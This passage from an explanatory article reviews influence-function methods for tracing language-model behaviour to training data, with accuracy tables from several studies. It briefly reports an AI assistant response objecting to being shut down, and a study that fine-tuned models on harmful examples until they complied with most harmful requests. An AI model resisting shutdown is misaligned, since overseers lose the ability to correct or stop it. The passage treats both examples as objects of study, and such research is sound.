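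The measurement in step 3 corrects part of the error from assuming independence. Suppose a layer has one weight, and a and s are both 2 on half the examples and both 0 on the rest. The gradient is 4 on half the examples and 0 on the rest, so its average square is 8. Assuming independence would give a curvature of 4, the average of a² times the average of s² (2 × 2). EK-FAC measures the 8 directly. In a larger layer, however, the directions still come from the independence assumption and may be wrong.

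Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC only to the MLP layers, which process each token separately and hold most of a transformer's parameters. They treated attention as fixed. Leaving out attention lowered EK-FAC's estimation accuracy on a small language model from 0.612 to 0.523, according to *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025).

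EK-FAC still requires a gradient for every candidate training sequence, and calculating these for the entire corpus would take as much compute as pre-training. Grosse and colleagues compressed the gradients of many responses so that they could score training sequences against all of them in one pass. They usually scanned at least 10 million sequences, a fraction of the corpus. In some experiments they scored only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the prompt and response. This misses influential text with different wording.

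### What the 2023 findings rest on

Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against the PBRF, not against retraining. On small networks and the 810-million-parameter language model, EK-FAC matched the PBRF about as well as LiSSA did, and better than a plain product of gradients. EK-FAC was also orders of magnitude faster than LiSSA when they scored several outputs. The language-model check covered five responses and did not include the three larger models. It supports the EK-FAC calculation for a model with 810 million parameters but meets none of the three standards above.

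Grosse and colleagues found that, for the 22-billion-parameter model, the most influential 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the response. Single sequences rarely changed a response's log-probability by more than 0.1. They concluded that typical outputs draw on many sequences and don't come from memorising a handful.

They also found more abstract connections in larger models. In one response, an AI assistant objected to being shut down. For the 810-million-parameter model, the most influential training sequences shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the response but were about unrelated subjects, such as Anglican bishops in the American colonies. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential sequence was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer pleads with the crew to stay. From such examples,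 they inferred that role-playing comes mainly from imitating similar behaviour in the training text, not from sophisticated planning.

The evidence for these interpretations is limited. Grosse and colleagues usually left out sequences whose influence was concentrated on a few tokens, because they often looked irrelevant. They could not tell whether this influence was real or an error in the method, but leaving the sequences out makes the lists look more relevant in either case. They also used an extra approximation for the largest models, so some of the differences between model sizes could come from that approximation. The responses came from a fine-tuned assistant, but the scores were calculated for smaller, pre-trained models, so the scores can't explain why the assistant chose one response over another.

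Training text had a significant influence only when phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the response. This finding has better independent support, since it agrees with the observation that language models trained on "A is B" often fail to infer "B is A".

### Finding the source of a fact

Facts allow a clearer test of retrieval, because one can check whether a document states them. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens of web text. Their method, TrackStar, compresses each passage's gradient to 65,536 numbers, corrects it with an approximate Hessian and scales it to length 1. This let them score all 365 million training passages for 5,415 facts.

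They compared TrackStar with BM25, a standard text-search formula that scores passages by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. A separate model judged whether each passage supported the fact. To measure the effect on the language model, they trained the finished model for one more step on a single passage and recorded the change in the correct answer's probability. The last column shows the average change over each method's top ten passages.

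| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Text embeddings | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| Gradient product | 1.5% | +0.04% |
| Gradient cosine | 39.3% | +1.95% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11% |

Text search was much better at finding passages that state the fact, while TrackStar was better at choosing passages that raised the answer's probability. In another test, on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, TrackStar's choices raised the probability by 0.90%, while sentences known to state the fact raised it by 0.52%. The text that states a fact most clearly therefore does not always strengthen the model's answer the most.

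The one-step test meets a limited version of the editing standard, because it adds text to a finished model. It doesn't measure what a passage contributed during pre-training. Chang and colleagues raise the possibility that if the model learned a common fact early, passages about that fact may have tiny gradients by the end. A one-step test also can't substitute for removal. In the logistic regression on clothing images, rankings after one gradient step barely agreed with those from the inverse Hessian.

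Results also depend on the number of candidates. Chang and colleagues scored TRAK by the average of 1/r, where r is the rank of the first supporting sentence. TRAK scored 0.401 with 300 distractors per fact and 0.001 with all 19.6 million sentences. Success on a small set of candidates is therefore weak evidence that a method can search a whole corpus.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used EK-FAC to compare factual recall with reasoning. They ranked 5 million pre-training documents by influence for 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions per model. For the factual questions, an answer appeared in the top 500 documents 55% of the time for a 7-billion-parameter model and 30% of the time for a 35-billion-parameter model. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero.

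Documents that influenced one mathematical question tended to influence others of the same type. For questions about the slope of a line, the 100 most influential documents included a formula or code for calculating slopes in 16 of 20 cases for the smaller model and in all 20 for the larger one. Ruis and colleagues concluded that the models had learned procedures and were not looking up answers. Influence was mostly uncorrelated across similarly worded questions that needed no reasoning, which supports their conclusion, although the format of the worked steps explained some of the correlation across the mathematical questions.

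These results meet only the retrieval standard. The 5 million documents were a small sample of the training data, so the most influential documents containing answers may have been outside it. However, Ruis and colleagues found answers to individual steps of 13 of 20 arithmetic questions in lower-ranked documents, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Training with and without the relevant text

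A document can state a fact without having taught it to the model. In *Under the Influence*, published in November 2026, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues check this by training a second model without the relevant text. They trained GPT-2-type models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens and tested four grammatical patterns:

- quantifiers after "there": "There are few cars", but not "There are all cars"
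- reflexive pronouns: "The boy hurt himself", but not "The boy hurt herself"
- question words that stay with their nouns: "Which girls ran?", but not "Which ran girls?"
- negative polarity items, which usually need a negative or similar context: "I'm not playing anymore", but not "I'm playing anymore".

For each pattern, they filtered out the sentences that contained it and trained again from the same initial parameters. The table gives the percentage of sentence pairs in which each model assigned the higher probability to the grammatical sentence, first after training on all the text and then after training without the filtered sentences. Guessing would give 50%.

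| Pattern | 68M tokens | 130M tokens | 1.3B tokens | 5.6B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers | 91.7 → 68.5 | 97.1 → 87.5 | 98.1 → 93.4 | 98.1 → 91.3 |
| Reflexives | 58.1 → 61.7 | 59.6 → 56.9 | 74.7 → 30.5 | 75.0 → 49.9 |
| Question words | 21.8 → 12.6 | 22.0 → 19.5 | 39.3 → 27.8 | 58.7 → 44.5 |
| Polarity items | 34.0 → 18.0 | 41.0 → 26.0 | 73.0 → 46.0 | 86.0 → 54.0 |

Filtering lowered accuracy in every case except reflexives at 68 million tokens. The small drop for quantifiers at 5.6 billion tokens may be partly due to the filter, which caught only 78% of the relevant sentences in a manual check.

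Filtering had less effect on facts. Sindlinger and colleagues considered only facts whose two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland, appeared together in at least ten sentences. Removing the relevant sentences lowered accuracy from 18.8% to 15.1% for a model trained on the general collection, and from 20.5% to 17.3% for one trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

On Wikipedia, the full model got 261 facts right that the filtered model missed, but the filtered model got 158 right that the full model missed. The two models saw their data in different orders, and there was only one seed, so many of the 261 differences could come from ordinary variation between runs rather than from removing particular sentences. This was much less of a problem for polarity items, where the counts were 33 and 1.

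The researchers then tested whether influence methods could find the filtered text, using only the cases that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. GradSim compares gradients without correcting for curvature. K-FAC is EK-FAC without the separately measured eigenvalues. Leaving them out made little difference here, and in a smaller test average precision was 56.1% with them and 55.9% without. Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by their influence on the grammatical sentence minus their influence on the ungrammatical one. The table gives the percentage of the top ten that contained the pattern, for the models trained on 5.6 billion tokens.

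| Pattern | Pairs tested | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers | 69 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 | below K-FAC |
| Reflexives | 354 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 | 100 |
| Question words | 191 | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 | similar to K-FAC |
| Polarity items | 33 | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 | below K-FAC |

K-FAC did best of the three influence methods on every grammatical pattern. TrackStar did best on facts, with K-FAC close behind, but precision reached at most 35% on the general collection and 26% on Wikipedia. Both figures are still far better than chance, because the filters for all the Wikipedia facts together removed only 1.2% of the sentences.

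BM25's results depend heavily on the design of the test. Its perfect score on reflexives is expected because the sentence pairs differ only in the reflexive pronoun, and the filter selected sentences by those same pronouns. The test for facts subtracts the score for a false statement, such as "Paris is in Germany", from the score for the true one, "Paris is in France". This cancels the word "Paris", so BM25 cannot favour sentences that mention both Paris and France over those that mention only France. Scored this way, BM25 did worse than the best influence method, which seems to contradict Chang and colleagues, but it improved substantially when ranking by the correct statement alone.

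K-FAC was also much less precise for reflexives and polarity items when the ranking used the grammatical sentence alone, without subtracting an alternative. Someone investigating an ordinary output may not know which alternative to subtract.

The amount of training data had only a modest effect on precision, except for reflexives, where precision was higher for models trained on less text. But at 68 million tokens, removing the reflexive sentences didn't lower accuracy, so precision can be high even when the retrieved kind of text had no measurable benefit.

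Many of the retrieved sentences without the target pattern were still related to it. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". For Wikipedia facts, 66% of K-FAC's top ten results mentioned only one of the two entities, and 19% mentioned both. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute these to scaling every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name in a short text more weight.

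The experiment can't show whether the model learned anything from these related sentences, because it didn't remove them separately. Sindlinger and colleagues describe a concurrent study in which Dai and colleagues did remove them separately, for 15 grammatical patterns. Removing the most influential sentences that the filters had missed lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences. That result meets the editing standard, with at most about 100 million tokens of training text.

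*Under the Influence* meets the retrieval standard better for some patterns than for others. Its retraining confirms that the filtered text mattered as a group, but the researchers selected that text with filters, not influence scores. They also did not compare the scores with the size of the change in the filtered model, so the study does not test whether the scores predict that change.

### Tests on fine-tuned models

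Fine-tuning takes much less compute than pre-training, so researchers can control the data and repeat the training. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) used LoRA to fine-tune 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral models on 20 harmful examples mixed with varying numbers of harmless ones. For each harmful response from the fine-tuned model, they checked whether each method ranked a harmful training example first. The table gives the success rates on Llama 2 for LiSSA, the faster approximation DataInf, and a search that compares the model's internal representations of the texts.

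| Harmful share of the data | LiSSA | DataInf | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95.0% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| 25% | 40.8% | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| 8% | 0.3% | 7.3% | 97.7% |

With 8% harmful data, neither influence method did better than picking an example at random. On Mistral, LiSSA reached 21.2%. Training on the mixed data raised Llama 2's rate of complying with harmful requests from 0.24% to 90.48%, while harmless data alone raised it only to 0.48%. The harmful examples clearly mattered as a group, so this is a serious failure of retrieval. Other versions of the method might still work, because the researchers didn't test EK-FAC and their formula doesn't scale gradients to equal length. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, that scaling raised the share of facts with a supporting passage from 1.5% to 39.3%.

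The success of representation similarity is also only evidence that it can retrieve related examples. Harmful requests resemble one another, so a similarity search would find a harmful training example whether or not it had affected the response.

Li and colleagues attribute the poor results of influence functions to errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged, and a flaw in the definition of influence, since a change in parameters need not change the model's behaviour. The last objection applies to scores based on the size of the parameter shift, but not to the usual score, which measures only the shift's estimated effect on the test loss.

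Ruis and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, removed the passages that most helped it predict 50 validation examples, and fine-tuned the original model again on the remaining text with five seeds. The table gives the average perplexity on those examples (higher is worse).

| Passages removed | Random choice | Gradient product | EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22.09 | 22.16 | 22.49 |
| 150 | 22.10 | 22.25 | 22.73 |
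| 300 | 22.15 | 22.45 | 23.05 |

Removing 300 passages chosen by EK-FAC raised perplexity by 0.90 more than removing 300 random ones, three times the extra increase from removing passages chosen by the gradient product. The spread between seeds was about 0.05, so noise can't explain the difference. Removing influential examples also lowered a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on reasoning and reading comprehension more than removing random examples did.

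These experiments meet the editing standard for fine-tuning but not the prediction standard, because Ruis and colleagues didn't compare the estimated changes with the measured ones. They offer the results as a reason to trust EK-FAC on pre-training data, but the support is indirect. Each fine-tuning run started from the same pre-trained parameters, which probably kept the runs closer together than separate pre-training runs would be. The GPT-2 runs also made only three passes over a small dataset. Removing the slope formulas from the pre-training data and retraining would directly test their conclusion about reasoning.
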